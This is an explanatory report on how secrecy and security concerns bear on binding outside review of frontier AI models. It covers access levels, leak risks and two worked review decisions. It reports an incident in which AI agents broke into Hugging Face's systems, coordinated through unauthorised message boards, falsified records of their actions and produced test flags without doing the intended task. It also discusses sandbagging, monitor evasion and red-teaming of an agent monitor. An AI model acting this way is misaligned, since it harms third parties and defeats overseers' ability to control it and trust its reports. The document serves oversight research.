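# Confidentiality and security objections to binding external review of frontier AI models

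## What binding outside review is, and why secrecy is an objection to it

In outside review of frontier AI, people who do not work for the developers examine the most capable AI models and the companies that build them. In most such reviews so far, the developer has invited the reviewers and decided for itself what to do about their findings. Some proposals would make review binding by letting outsiders forbid, or set conditions on, a model's training, its use inside the company or its release. Developers and others object that anyone with enough access to make such decisions could also do serious damage by leaking what they have seen or letting someone steal it.

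### Advisory and binding review

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines "frontier" as covering any general-purpose model or system whose performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A model can therefore drop out of the category without changing. The core of a model is its weights, the numbers it learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner. A checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved at one point in training. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, says that since the launch of GPT-4, outside teams have tested early checkpoints of its models before release.

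A reviewer is any outside person or body that examines a developer's models or safety practices, whether called an evaluator, assessor or auditor. Review is advisory when the developer may ignore the findings. For example, METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, published reviews in October and November 2026 of two sections of a risk report by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. Anthropic was free to decide how to respond. Review is binding when the developer must obey the outcome. One proposed example is the international authority, modeled on drug regulation, that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for in November 2026. According to Libnanews' *AI*, companies would have to bring it evidence of benefits and harms before putting a model on the market.

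A law can require a developer to undergo review but leave it free to disregard the result, so compulsory review is not always binding. The FRONTIER Act, a bill that two members of the US House of Representatives introduced in July 2026, has elements of both compulsory and binding review. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reports that an independent organisation would have to determine that a company's safety protocols keep catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. This requirement would apply only to developers with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years, according to amuse on X's *National AI Rules Should Not Become a Privilege for Incumbents*, a commentary on the bill. Other large developers would face annual audits of whether they follow their own published frameworks. A separate section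 covers emergency restrictions on models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk. Another member of the House, Josh Gottheimer, considers third-party audits insufficient and wants mandatory government review of the most advanced models.

### Three claims about what could leak

The secrecy objection combines three claims, and they are worth separating because each concerns different material and a different route out of the building.

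**Outside review could expose the weights to theft.** Thorough testing often needs more than the public product, and every extra account, machine or copy through which outsiders reach a model gives a thief another way in. The developer cannot recall a stolen copy or make the thief keep the filters and monitoring that surround the public version. Even an honest, careful reviewer could put the model at risk if their computer security were weaker than the developer's. *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from the US government agency NTIA, warns that outside access can endanger both a developer's trade secrets and its controls against misuse. It also reports that one organisation told the agency auditors need resources to simulate the access a malicious actor would have after stealing a model's architecture and parameters. On that view, reviewers need much of what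 a thief would steal in order to judge how dangerous a theft would be.

**Reviewers could pass on trade secrets.** A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. In October 2026 Reuters reported, citing unnamed sources, that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that reviewers working inside their offices could carry proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having company staff observe the reviewers at work and barring reviewers from working at another laboratory at the same time. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture of its models from METR for this reason. Stealing weights requires copying a very large file, but the knowledge that a certain training method works may fit into one sentence, and even an honest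 reviewer cannot forget it before advising the next client. Withholding all such information could deprive reviewers of evidence they need. Another of Reuters' sources said that what the companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk.

**Reviewers could spread hazardous evaluation details.** These are test questions, answers or transcripts that could help someone cause serious harm. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says one reason not to publish all safety information is that some of it could help malicious actors. Biology is the clearest example. To judge whether a model would help someone make a dangerous pathogen, a reviewer has to read the model's answers, and the more alarming ones are also more useful to anyone trying to make one. In computer security, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood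 Research, another safety nonprofit, spent three weeks in October attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents, and found a number of new vulnerabilities. Until OpenAI repaired them, a full account would have shown others how to evade the monitor. A reviewer's published findings can therefore leak hazardous details, and much of the harm falls on people outside the company.

Brundage and colleagues accept that many safety and security details are rightly confidential, but they see this as a reason for outside review, because someone independent of the developer should see the evidence that the public cannot. They point out that companies already show sensitive information, under controlled terms, to financial auditors, potential buyers and the specialists they hire to break into their networks. The comparison works reasonably well for trade secrets but is weaker for model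 weights, because someone who steals weights gets a working copy of the product, whereas stolen accounts give information about the business.

### What the power to decide adds

Much of this risk comes from the reviewer's access to the model, whatever the reviewer may do with the findings. According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's November 2026 agreements already let advisory reviewers see checkpoints, source code and training data where an assessment needs them. Giving reviewers the power to block a release or set conditions on it would still make the secrecy problem harder.

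One reason is that binding review needs more evidence than advisory review. An advisory reviewer can leave a question open. Apollo Research, which is assessing whether OpenAI's models might work covertly against their developer, plans to list in its published findings the questions it could not assess. A binding reviewer has to permit or forbid a release, so it cannot leave such questions open. A mistaken refusal may cost the developer months of revenue and a mistaken approval may endanger the public, so somebody will demand to see the reasons for either decision. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four assurance levels. At the lower levels the auditor relies more heavily on what the company provides, and only at the highest can the auditor rule out significant deception. They describe the lowest level as the peak of current practice and consider the top two not yet feasible. A developer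 waiting for permission has a stronger motive to slant its evidence than one waiting for comments, so binding review tends to need the higher levels, which require the deepest access.

Current reviews often fall well short of that. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. Under a voluntary standard among evaluators, a review often needs 20 business days or more. A reviewer would find it hard to defend either refusing or approving a release after only four.

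Placing the burden of proof on the developer, as in Hinton's proposal modelled on drug approval, can reduce the need for compulsory access. The developer chooses what to disclose, and the reviewer refuses permission if the evidence is too weak. But the reviewer then has to rely on evidence selected by the party with the most to gain from approval.

Binding review would also change what happens when a developer withholds material. At present, a developer that fears a leak can keep material back and let the review continue without it, or end the arrangement. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI may withhold information from Apollo on grounds of "technical infeasibility, security risks, or IP protection". Gyges (2026) complains in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has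 over it. Under binding review, a developer that withheld material would be ordered to produce it or refused permission. It would lose its simplest protection against leaks. It would also lose an easy way of keeping bad news from a reviewer, which for supporters is much of the purpose of binding review. METR and Redwood investigated after OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to Reuters, the investigators received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last of three visits, after they had pointed out gaps in the data.

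A binding decision also needs a record, because a developer that is refused a release will want to contest the refusal, and can do so fairly only if the reviewer has written down its reasons and kept the evidence. The FRONTIER Act's emergency restrictions, for instance, come with administrative review and limited review by the courts. Each stage adds readers, including officials, judges and lawyers, and probably more stored copies. Advisory review usually protects sensitive material by redaction, the removal of passages from a report before others may read it. Redaction may be tolerable in a public report, but an appeal body cannot test a refusal if the grounds for it are redacted. Brundage and colleagues suggest publishing summaries or redacted versions while sharing full reports with boards, executives and, in some cases, regulators. This limits who can read the full report, but a complete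 and highly sensitive document still exists.

Finally, the power to decide makes the reviewer more attractive to spies and traders. Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Anthropic has filed its S-1, the registration document for selling shares to the US public. Once a developer's shares trade, early word that a reviewer will block its next model would be worth money even to someone with no interest in how the model works. Spies would be drawn to reviewers because, if only a few organisations qualify, each may hold material from several competing developers. Both points are inferences from incentives. A damning advisory report could also move a share price, but a formal refusal affects revenue more directly and becomes public on a particular date.

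### Where things stood in late 2026

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving "employee-like access" to embedded reviewers, who work inside a developer's offices and systems for weeks or months. In the passage that Gyges quotes, they are to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models and training. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a similar pledge the same day. Evaluators answered with an open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), asking for independence from the companies, full editorial control and openness about methods and access.

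The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on September 29, signed by President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, the companies promised four layers of control: internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that receives the findings and ensures the company fixes any problems. The authority to act on an outsider's findings therefore stays inside the company. The accord creates no new legal requirements, and it doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

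The first embedded reviews began soon afterwards. Anthropic announced on October 15 that a METR team had started work, and OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on November 16, on narrower terms than Altman's pledge had suggested.

None of the terms that the companies and reviewers have announced for these agreements gives a reviewer the power to stop a release, but the full contracts are not public. They bargained instead over the developer's power to block a reviewer's publication. Anthropic has given up that power in METR's case, except for narrowly defined redactions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

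NPR reported around the time of the accord that no law required third-party evaluation. The European Union's AI Act recommends it to large developers and gives enforcement powers to public authorities. In mid-September, the FRONTIER Act was still waiting for a committee hearing (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

The evidence on how outside review handles secrets comes mostly from advisory review. Developers chose these reviewers and could hold back whatever worried them most, so an absence of leaks would be weak evidence that a reviewer who could demand everything would keep secrets. The reviewers also had their own reasons for restraint. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood acknowledged that the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted, edited and redacted their Hugging Face findings. A reviewer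 with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about that.

Anyone designing or judging a binding review has to establish first what the reviewer must see, and then what harm a leak of that material would do. The next step is to consider the possible safeguards and how much each would hinder the review: controlled access inside the developer's systems, secure hardware and cryptographic proofs, vetting of reviewers, legal protection for trade secrets, summaries in place of raw material, and limits on what reviewers keep and publish.

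## Deciding what the reviewer must see

The evidence a reviewer needs depends on what the reviewer has to decide, and it can differ greatly between two decisions about the same model. Requiring "full access" before defining the decision exposes secrets for no clear purpose.

### Working back from the decision

A designer can list the evidence a reviewer needs by working backwards from the decision. The designer writes down the exact question, such as whether a model could break into a well-defended network without human help, and then lists the ways a reviewer might answer it wrongly. For example, a model that fails a hacking test may lack the skill, but it may also have refused, been blocked by a filter, had poor tools or deliberately underperformed. For each possible mistake, the designer asks what evidence would expose it and how to supply that evidence while revealing as little as possible.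 The developer can withhold material that would not expose any mistake.

A reviewer usually needs to see more to approve a model than to refuse it. Getting the model to do something dangerous is good evidence against release even when much else stays hidden, but if the reviewer tries and fails, a better attempt might still succeed. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) argue for wider access largely because it reduces false negatives, where tests miss a real danger. They say it also reduces false alarms, because evaluators can rerun tests and put the results in context.

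### Four kinds of access

Discussions of auditing usually distinguish three depths of access to the model itself, plus access to the records and people around it.

**Black-box access** lets a reviewer send prompts and read the answers. In Charnock and colleagues' scheme, it can go well beyond a public account and include checkpoints, a safeguards-off model (a version without the refusals and filters that protect the public product) and the raw reasoning, which is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. With these, the reviewer can find dangerous abilities and estimate how much the filters hold back. But nobody can try every prompt, so the result depends on the reviewer's skill. Black-box methods have also proved unreliable for finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off.

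**Grey-box access** adds a partial view of the model's workings. The reviewer may see log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to produce each possible next word, and can use them to estimate, without drawing thousands of samples, how often a dangerous answer would appear. The reviewer may also fine-tune the model by training it further on chosen examples, to bring out abilities that ordinary prompts miss. A reviewer can still overlook a behaviour that only shows up deeper in the network.

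**White-box access** gives the reviewer access to the model's whole computation. The reviewer can read and change the activations (the numbers that pass through the network as it produces an answer) and use gradients, which measure how small changes inside the model would alter its output. These tools can uncover behaviour that prompting misses, and reviewers can use them to look for internal signs of lying. But activations do not come with labels, so a reviewer may misread them. They also give little direct evidence of why the developer trained the model as it did or how the developer will use it. According to Charnock and colleagues, no outside evaluator had piloted white-box methods on a closed commercial model by January 2026.

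**Outside-the-box access** means access to material about the model, including training data, code, internal test results, deployment settings, incident logs and conversations with staff. Charnock and colleagues put most of this under "model information". This access lets a reviewer check the company's claims and notice what the company never tested. But records contain only what somebody chose to record, and cannot show how the model will respond to an input nobody has tried.

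### Access levels and assurance levels

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels. Each includes everything in the level above it in the table.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time | Possible use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, safeguards-off versions, raw reasoning and filters the reviewer can switch off | Topics covered in or excluded from training, system prompt, company statements about its own tests, design and performance of filters | At least 20 business days | Minor updates and low-risk models |
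| AL2 | Log-probabilities, fine-tuning on the reviewer's data, control over sampling, filter responses | Tool and data configurations, detailed descriptions of test methods | At least 20 business days | Large jumps in capability |
| AL3 | Full activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the reviewer sets, direct access to filters | Breakdown of training data and how the company selected it, full internal reports and transcripts, internal access rules | More than 20 business days | Large jumps in capability where deployment depends on the results |

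The levels are meant to define the "appropriate" access that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires for outside evaluators. Charnock and colleagues read AL1 as the minimum under the code, although outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week. They consider AL2 feasible today. They acknowledge that the code can be read differently and that they had to rely on what companies have made public.

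The last row, read literally, would wrongly put most binding reviews of powerful models at AL3, because a binding reviewer's results always determine deployment. Charnock and colleagues say that a company need not offer the same level on every dimension, and they recommend using the scheme as a menu. A decision may need deep access to the model but hardly any information about its training, or the reverse.

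The assurance levels that Brundage and colleagues propose measure something different, namely how far other people can rely on the reviewer's conclusion:

- **AAL-1** is their baseline for all frontier developers. The reviewer can speak mainly about particular systems.
- **AAL-2** is their near-term goal for the most advanced developers. The reviewer sees more non-public information, takes less on the company's word and examines the company as a whole.
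- **AAL-3** requires the reviewer to take still fewer assumptions for granted and to cover the full range of relevant systems, processes and risks.
- **AAL-4** is the level at which the reviewer can rule out significant deception by the company.

Deep access does not guarantee high assurance. A reviewer could study every activation of a model and still have only the developer's word that it is the model the company runs. Since Brundage and colleagues do not think AAL-3 or AAL-4 is feasible yet, anyone making a binding decision now will have to trust the developer on some points, and should list those points in the decision. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to state the assumptions behind their findings, and the findings to lapse when those assumptions stop holding. A binding approval could work the same way, expiring if, say, the developer retrains the model.

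### What deeper access adds

More access does not always produce a better review. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured the value of access by training small neural networks, called probes, to do an auditor's job. They varied how far inside the target model a probe could look, how many queries it could use, and its size, which represented the auditor's computing power. They ran every combination 64 times on each of three tasks.

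One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. Across 1,650 small classifiers, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10 once the probe had at least 10,000 parameters. Looking inside the classifiers cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This is expected, because the gap is a property of the outputs, which the auditor can already see.

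The researchers also tested whether a probe could catch a developer who cheated by answering a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen so that the answer flipped but looked about as confident as before. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, probes given only the final predictions scored about 0.50, however many queries or parameters they had. On average, access to the raw score behind each prediction added 0.08, the hidden layer nearest the output added 0.06 and the layer nearest the input added 0.05. Together, these gains bring the score to only about 0.69, although the average includes probes with very little data.

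The lie detection experiments used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. A probe given 3,000 transcripts but no access to the hidden layers scored 0.90, while one given only 100 transcripts and a single hidden layer scored 0.92. With 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer, the score rose to 0.98, and each further layer added 0.01 or less on average. The probes did far worse on kinds of lie that were not in their training data. Even with full access and the most data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for one kind of lie deeper access lowered the score.

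Goyal and colleagues conclude that reviewers and developers can sometimes bargain, with the developer offering more queries or computing power in place of model internals. Where this trade works, it would ease the secrecy problem. It works well for the fairness gap and partly for lies, but fails completely for the cheating developer when the auditor sees only predictions. Charnock and colleagues, by contrast, say that the different aspects of access do not appear to be substitutable. Their example is a backdoor, which may be very hard to find by prompting even for someone who has the whole training dataset. The two groups disagree less than it seems, because Charnock and colleagues weighed model access against documents and time, whereas Goyal and colleagues weighed it against queries and computing power.

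The cheating experiment matters most for binding review because the developer has a motive to slant its evidence. It is only suggestive, however, because the classifiers were tiny, with five inputs each, and none of the three experiments gave the auditor weights or training data. The experiments support examining more than a model's answers when the developer may be dishonest, but they do not establish how much more a reviewer of a frontier model needs to see.

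### Using a model without holding a copy

Developers often object to "giving reviewers the weights", which can mean letting them use the weights, inspect them, or possess a copy. A reviewer uses the weights by sending prompts to a model that runs on them. A reviewer inspects them by reading activations or gradients, or by running an analysis program on the developer's machines. Only a reviewer who possesses a copy can run the model elsewhere, and only then can the weights be stolen from the reviewer's own computers. Structured access means letting reviewers use or inspect a model through controlled tools without giving them a copy.

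Reviewers do not need their own copy of the weights, even for white-box work. Charnock and colleagues point out that reviewers can do this work through an interface that leaves the weights on the developer's servers, or at the developer's offices. One organisation told the NTIA that auditors should be able to simulate a theft of the model, and this does not require a copy either. A reviewer can retrain the model on the developer's servers to remove its refusals, much as a thief would, and see what it can then do.

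Even in binding review, where more depends on the result, having a copy would not stop a developer from showing the reviewer a tamer model than the one it plans to release, because the developer could hand over a copy of the tamer model. The reviewer needs proof that the model under review matches the one in use. Secure enclaves, hardware that hides data and programs even from a machine's operator, may help to supply that proof.

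Another argument for giving reviewers a copy of the model is that a developer can withdraw a model it only lets them use. After the Hugging Face attack, for example, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the main model involved, and the outside investigators could not query it. OpenAI said its own researchers could not use it either. A copy would have let the investigators query the model, but so would a legal duty to preserve it and run it for them under supervision.

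The best argument for giving the reviewer a copy of the model is that the reviewer could then keep its test questions private. When tests run on the developer's machines, the developer may be able to read the questions and prepare its next model for them. But keeping the questions private only requires a computer that the developer does not control, so a secure shared site might work as well as the reviewer's own machine.

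So binding review requires dependable access, which the law can order, but none of these arguments shows that it requires a copy. But inspection also carries a risk. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used log-probabilities to work out a model's size and architecture, and they warn that deeper access could let someone reconstruct parts of a model or even its weights. A developer can reasonably ask for limits on how much internal data leaves its systems.

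### First worked decision: is the model below a cyber threshold?

Suppose a regulator will permit a release only if the model, with its safeguards off, is below a set level of hacking ability. The worst mistake would be to take a hidden ability for a missing one. Working back from that gives the following list:

- **The threshold itself**, in writing, with examples of what would cross it.
- **A safeguards-off model with its filters switched off**, because a refusal can look like an inability.
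- **The raw reasoning**, which helps a reviewer to tell whether the model failed, refused or held back.
- **Good tools and a large computing budget**, comparable to what a capable attacker would use.
- **The test tasks and full transcripts**, in addition to the scores.
- **The company's own cyber results**, including any that conflict with each other.
- **At least 20 business days**, so that the reviewer can repair faulty tests and run them again.
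- **A comparison with the release version**, since developers may change a model during the review.

The Hugging Face attack shows why a reviewer needs more than scores. The OpenAI agents responsible were taking ExploitGym, a test in which a model must break into a program through one particular flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) cites an estimate by the test's creators that about 30 to 40 per cent of the programs cannot be broken into that way. A reviewer who saw only the scores might mistake failures on those tasks for limits of the model. The scores could also be too high, because the agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything, and METR's understanding is that OpenAI's scoring would have accepted them. A reviewer would find either problem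 by studying the tasks and transcripts.

Nearly everything on this list falls within AL1, although the reviewer may want full transcripts of the company's own tests, which Charnock and colleagues place at AL3. A reviewer who suspects the model of underperforming on purpose could add fine-tuning from AL2. Nothing on the list requires access to the model's architecture, training data or training methods. The raw reasoning has commercial value, which is why OpenAI restricted how much of it METR could publish, but a reviewer can read it without publishing it. The main danger in this review is that somebody misuses the safeguards-off model or the attacks it produces.

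### Second worked decision: did training reward subverting oversight?

Suppose the regulator must decide whether a developer may continue a training run after its models have evaded the checks on them. The regulator needs to know whether training rewarded the evasion. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a scoring program rates each attempt, and training makes highly rated behaviour more likely. If a model can earn a high score by deceiving the scorer or disabling a monitor, training may teach it to do that.

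METR proposed that investigators establish, after serious incidents, what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

Tests of the finished model cannot settle the matter. A model may evade a monitor because training rewarded evasion, because it read about evasion in its training text, or because it worked out the trick on the spot. To tell these apart, the reviewer needs a history of the training:

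- **The training tasks and the code of the scoring programs**, to see what a model could gain by cheating.
- **Transcripts from training, with the reward each attempt received**, drawn by the reviewer from the full set.
- **Checkpoints from before and after the behaviour appeared**, to narrow down when the model learned it.
- **Any data meant to teach related habits**, such as cooperation between agents.
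- **Monitoring alerts and the changes staff made in response**, because staff might have trained the model to avoid setting off alerts without removing the behaviour behind them.
- **Interviews with the people who ran the training**, who may know about changes that nobody wrote down.

The Hugging Face case offers leads for each of the first four. OpenAI has said publicly that its agents were using unauthorised message boards during training from May 2026. One OpenAI researcher told the investigators that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain cases, which might explain why they took orders from one another. METR noticed that agents worked hard to falsify the record of their actions but seemed not to care whether a scorer read their reasoning, and thought this habit might have come from reinforcement learning. The investigators could not check any of these explanations,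 because their agreement with OpenAI excluded the question of how the behaviour arose.

Some experimental evidence also supports asking for this much. Goyal and colleagues describe an earlier exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. A team with the weights and the training data found it, while a team that could only send prompts did not. Because the successful team had both, the comparison does not separate the effect of the weights from that of the data.

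This list covers far more trade secrets than the one for the cyber threshold. A company's training tasks and scoring programs are a large part of how it makes its models better than its rivals'. Charnock and colleagues put detailed information about training data at AL3 and warn that competitors could copy the methods it reveals. As far as they could tell in January 2026, no frontier company had given outsiders more than the AL1 summary.

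It is also hard to limit what the reviewer must see to answer the question. One scoring program that rewards evasion is enough for a "yes", but a "no" requires a search of the whole training run, because the fault could be anywhere. A reviewer can see less confidential material by starting from known misbehaviour and tracing it back to the tasks where it first appeared. The reviewer has no obvious need for the model's architecture or for the techniques that make training cheaper. But this narrower search relies on the developer's logs to identify the right tasks, and a developer with something to hide would have a reason to direct the reviewer to the wrong ones.

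### The Hugging Face investigation: needs found during the review

Even a careful list will miss things that a reviewer discovers only after starting work, as three investigators found at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. On July 29, Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research agreed with the company on seven questions. The questions covered which models took part in the attack, what instructions the agents had, what they did and why, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned repairs. The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI's offices.

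The investigators began with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had selected. They returned on August 5 and 6, partly to ask how OpenAI had put the data together, and learned that it had searched for signs of the break-in. Such a search can miss agents that helped organise the work without leaving those signs. The investigators described this gap in their second report to the company, and OpenAI invited them back for a third two-day visit on August 15 and 16. This time it gave them 1,196 transcripts, some of which they already had, chosen by whether an agent had used the message board through which the agents coordinated the attack.

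The additional data and discussions changed the findings. The investigators had thought "PHASEONE" in the agents' messages meant a stage of a large project. They did not learn until the third visit that it was the name of an agent, usually one that had given hundreds of assignments to others. They could also now test whether the data was complete, by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their data accounted for well over 95 per cent of the relevant activity on the board. They could run this test because they had two overlapping records of the same events, which are worth requesting in any review where the developer selects the data.

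Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes, so the investigators used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them. Its cyber filters hindered the work until OpenAI provided a version without them. The company also raised the processing limit from 40 million tokens a minute on the first visit to 400 million on the last. The investigators used about $400,000 of free computing credits. About 5 per cent of the attacking agents were also running on GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR could not rule out that the model had misled the investigators about what the transcripts contained.

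The investigators did not receive some material. They could not search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves and had to ask for each dataset. The transcripts did not include times for individual actions, so the investigators had to estimate them and checked the estimates against 20 exact times from OpenAI. OpenAI said the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the published report, except for a broad description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators' private report contained more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. OpenAI allowed thirty in the public version, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI also removed figures on the volume of data, details of how the agents' working environments reset, and an account of how the main model was trained and used. The report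 opens with a statement that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the investigators' conclusions. This assurance is useful but covers only the seven questions. Someone trying to decide whether training had rewarded the behaviour would especially have wanted the missing account of the model's training.

METR praised OpenAI for being forthcoming and called the exercise an excellent precedent. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, criticised OpenAI for imposing "extremely restrictive terms" and suggested that the law should require companies to accept outside investigation after sufficiently serious incidents. Both reactions are reasonable, since OpenAI supplied much more than it had first agreed to, but the investigators had no right to any of it.

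If a regulator had fixed the evidence list on the first day, these investigators would have had only 285 transcripts and would not have corrected their misunderstanding of PHASEONE. Binding review therefore needs to let reviewers request more evidence as they work. Brundage and colleagues likewise want auditors to be able to adjust their scope when new issues emerge. Developers will worry that this power has no limit. One reasonable limit would be to require the reviewer to explain, with each new request, which possible mistake in the decision the material would help rule out. The scope of the power also matters. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the main model in the attack was an internal research prototype that the company never intended to release. A reviewer with authority only over releases would have had no decision to make about that model and no grounds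 to request any evidence.

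## Estimating what could leak, how, and at what cost

After deciding what the reviewer must see, the designer of a review has to estimate the expected harm from a leak, which depends on how likely the leak is and how much damage it would do. The most likely leaks are not always the most harmful. Model weights are hard to steal but could do lasting damage in the wrong hands, whereas a launch date can easily slip out in conversation but is worthless a month later. Only the risk added by the review counts against it, because the developer's staff and suppliers could leak the same material without a review.

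### What each kind of leak would cost

The table covers seven kinds of information that a reviewer might handle. The time spans are rough judgements.

| Information | Who would want it | What harm follows | How long it stays valuable | Can anyone undo the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Foreign states, rival developers, criminals | The thief can run the model without filters and retrain it for attacks | Until equally capable models are freely available, perhaps one to three years | No. The owner cannot recall a copy |
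| Training methods | Rival developers, foreign states | Rivals catch up without paying for the research, and dangerous abilities may spread sooner | Months to a few years, until others find the same method or a better one | Rarely. A court can award damages, but nobody can unlearn a method |
| Use of a safeguards-off model | Criminals, state hackers | The model helps with cyberattacks or weapons | As long as the access lasts | Partly. The developer can cut off access, but the user keeps the answers |
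| Hazardous evaluation details | Terrorists, criminals, states, and developers who want high test scores | Someone uses the answers to cause harm, or a developer trains on the questions and spoils the test | Until repair for a software flaw, decades for some biology | Software owners can repair flaws. Nobody can withdraw biological knowledge |
| Security arrangements | Anyone planning to steal the rest | A later theft becomes easier | Days for a password, years for the design of a network | Mostly, if the developer pays to change them |
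| Customer data | Criminals, customers' rivals, states | Fraud, blackmail, exposure of private or business affairs | Years, for most personal facts | Rarely |
| Market-moving news | Traders, rivals | Some investors profit unfairly at the expense of others | Until the announcement, usually days or months | Partly. Courts can sometimes recover the profits |

Some of these losses fall on the developer and others on the public. A developer estimating the losses from a review is likely to count its own first, so a regulator should ask for separate estimates of the two.

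Reviewers already make rankings of this kind. In a post about its security, METR (2026) sorts its data into four categories, from least to most sensitive. The first is published material. The second covers unpublished results and access keys for public models. The third covers outputs from private models, raw reasoning, and keys to models that are unreleased or lack their safeguards. The fourth covers architectures, training processes, release dates and internal incidents. METR calls the scheme simplified. It suits an organisation that depends on developers' trust, but a ranking by danger to the public would probably put a key to a model without safeguards well above a release date.

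Information can leak without anyone passing on a document. In February, METR (2026) described its confidentiality policy and warned that staff could accidentally breach confidentiality by forecasting on public prediction markets about matters they have inside knowledge of. Even confirming that METR does not have access to a model can reveal something by exclusion. A binding reviewer would find these risks harder to manage because traders would be waiting for its decisions.

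Many reviews can avoid using customer data. The two decisions worked through earlier, on hacking ability and on training rewards, do not require it. Developers can also store less of it. *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards* (Kovacs, 2026) describes a new Anthropic system that combines automated monitoring for misuse with zero data retention, under which the company does not store what customers send. This prevents reviewers from leaking customer records, but also from searching them for signs of misuse.

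### How material could get out

Much of the discussion of weight theft goes back to *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which Sella Nevo and colleagues wrote for RAND, a US research organisation. It describes dozens of ways to attack weights and sets out five levels of security, each intended to stop a stronger attacker than the last, from amateurs to the most capable states.

Since then, copying a model without its weights has become a bigger concern. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's outputs so that it picks up some of the same abilities. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models. *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls*, in the newsletter Transformer, reports that two senior US officials called the practice "stealing" in July 2026, after the release of Kimi K3, another strong Chinese model.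 It adds that nobody knows how much of Kimi's ability came from distillation and how much from its developers' own ingenuity.

Reviewer access could make distillation (training a copy of a model on its outputs) easier, because a reviewer's account may return raw reasoning or log-probabilities, which are more useful for this than the public product's answers. But any paying customer could already attempt distillation, so the few accounts that reviewers hold are a small part of the risk, especially if the developer logs their queries.

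Attackers also have better tools than they had in 2024. In May 2026, METR observed intruders making heavy use of AI agents to search its systems for weaknesses. *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), from the news-summary site AiSeek, reports that outside researchers at a group called Cathedral used an agent to find a way into Anthropic's internal systems in October. If that report is accurate, defences that were adequate for a reviewer two years ago may no longer be adequate.

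The most detailed analysis of leaks through reviewers comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on three workshops and the views of 39 experts, including staff of AI developers. Google supported the project. They divide the risks into seven categories:

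- Model theft: someone obtains a working copy, either by taking the weights or by distillation.
- Capability reconstruction: someone learns enough about how the developer built the model to make a similar one.
- Model manipulation: someone alters the model, for example by removing its safety controls.
- Jailbreak or safety bypass: someone gets past the safety controls without altering the model.
- Accidental exposure: someone reveals sensitive material by mistake.
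- Credential compromise: someone gets hold of a reviewer's login details.
- Access persistence: a reviewer's access stays open after the review, and somebody misuses it.

Any of these may end in what Hurel and colleagues call weaponisation, where somebody uses the model's abilities to do real harm.

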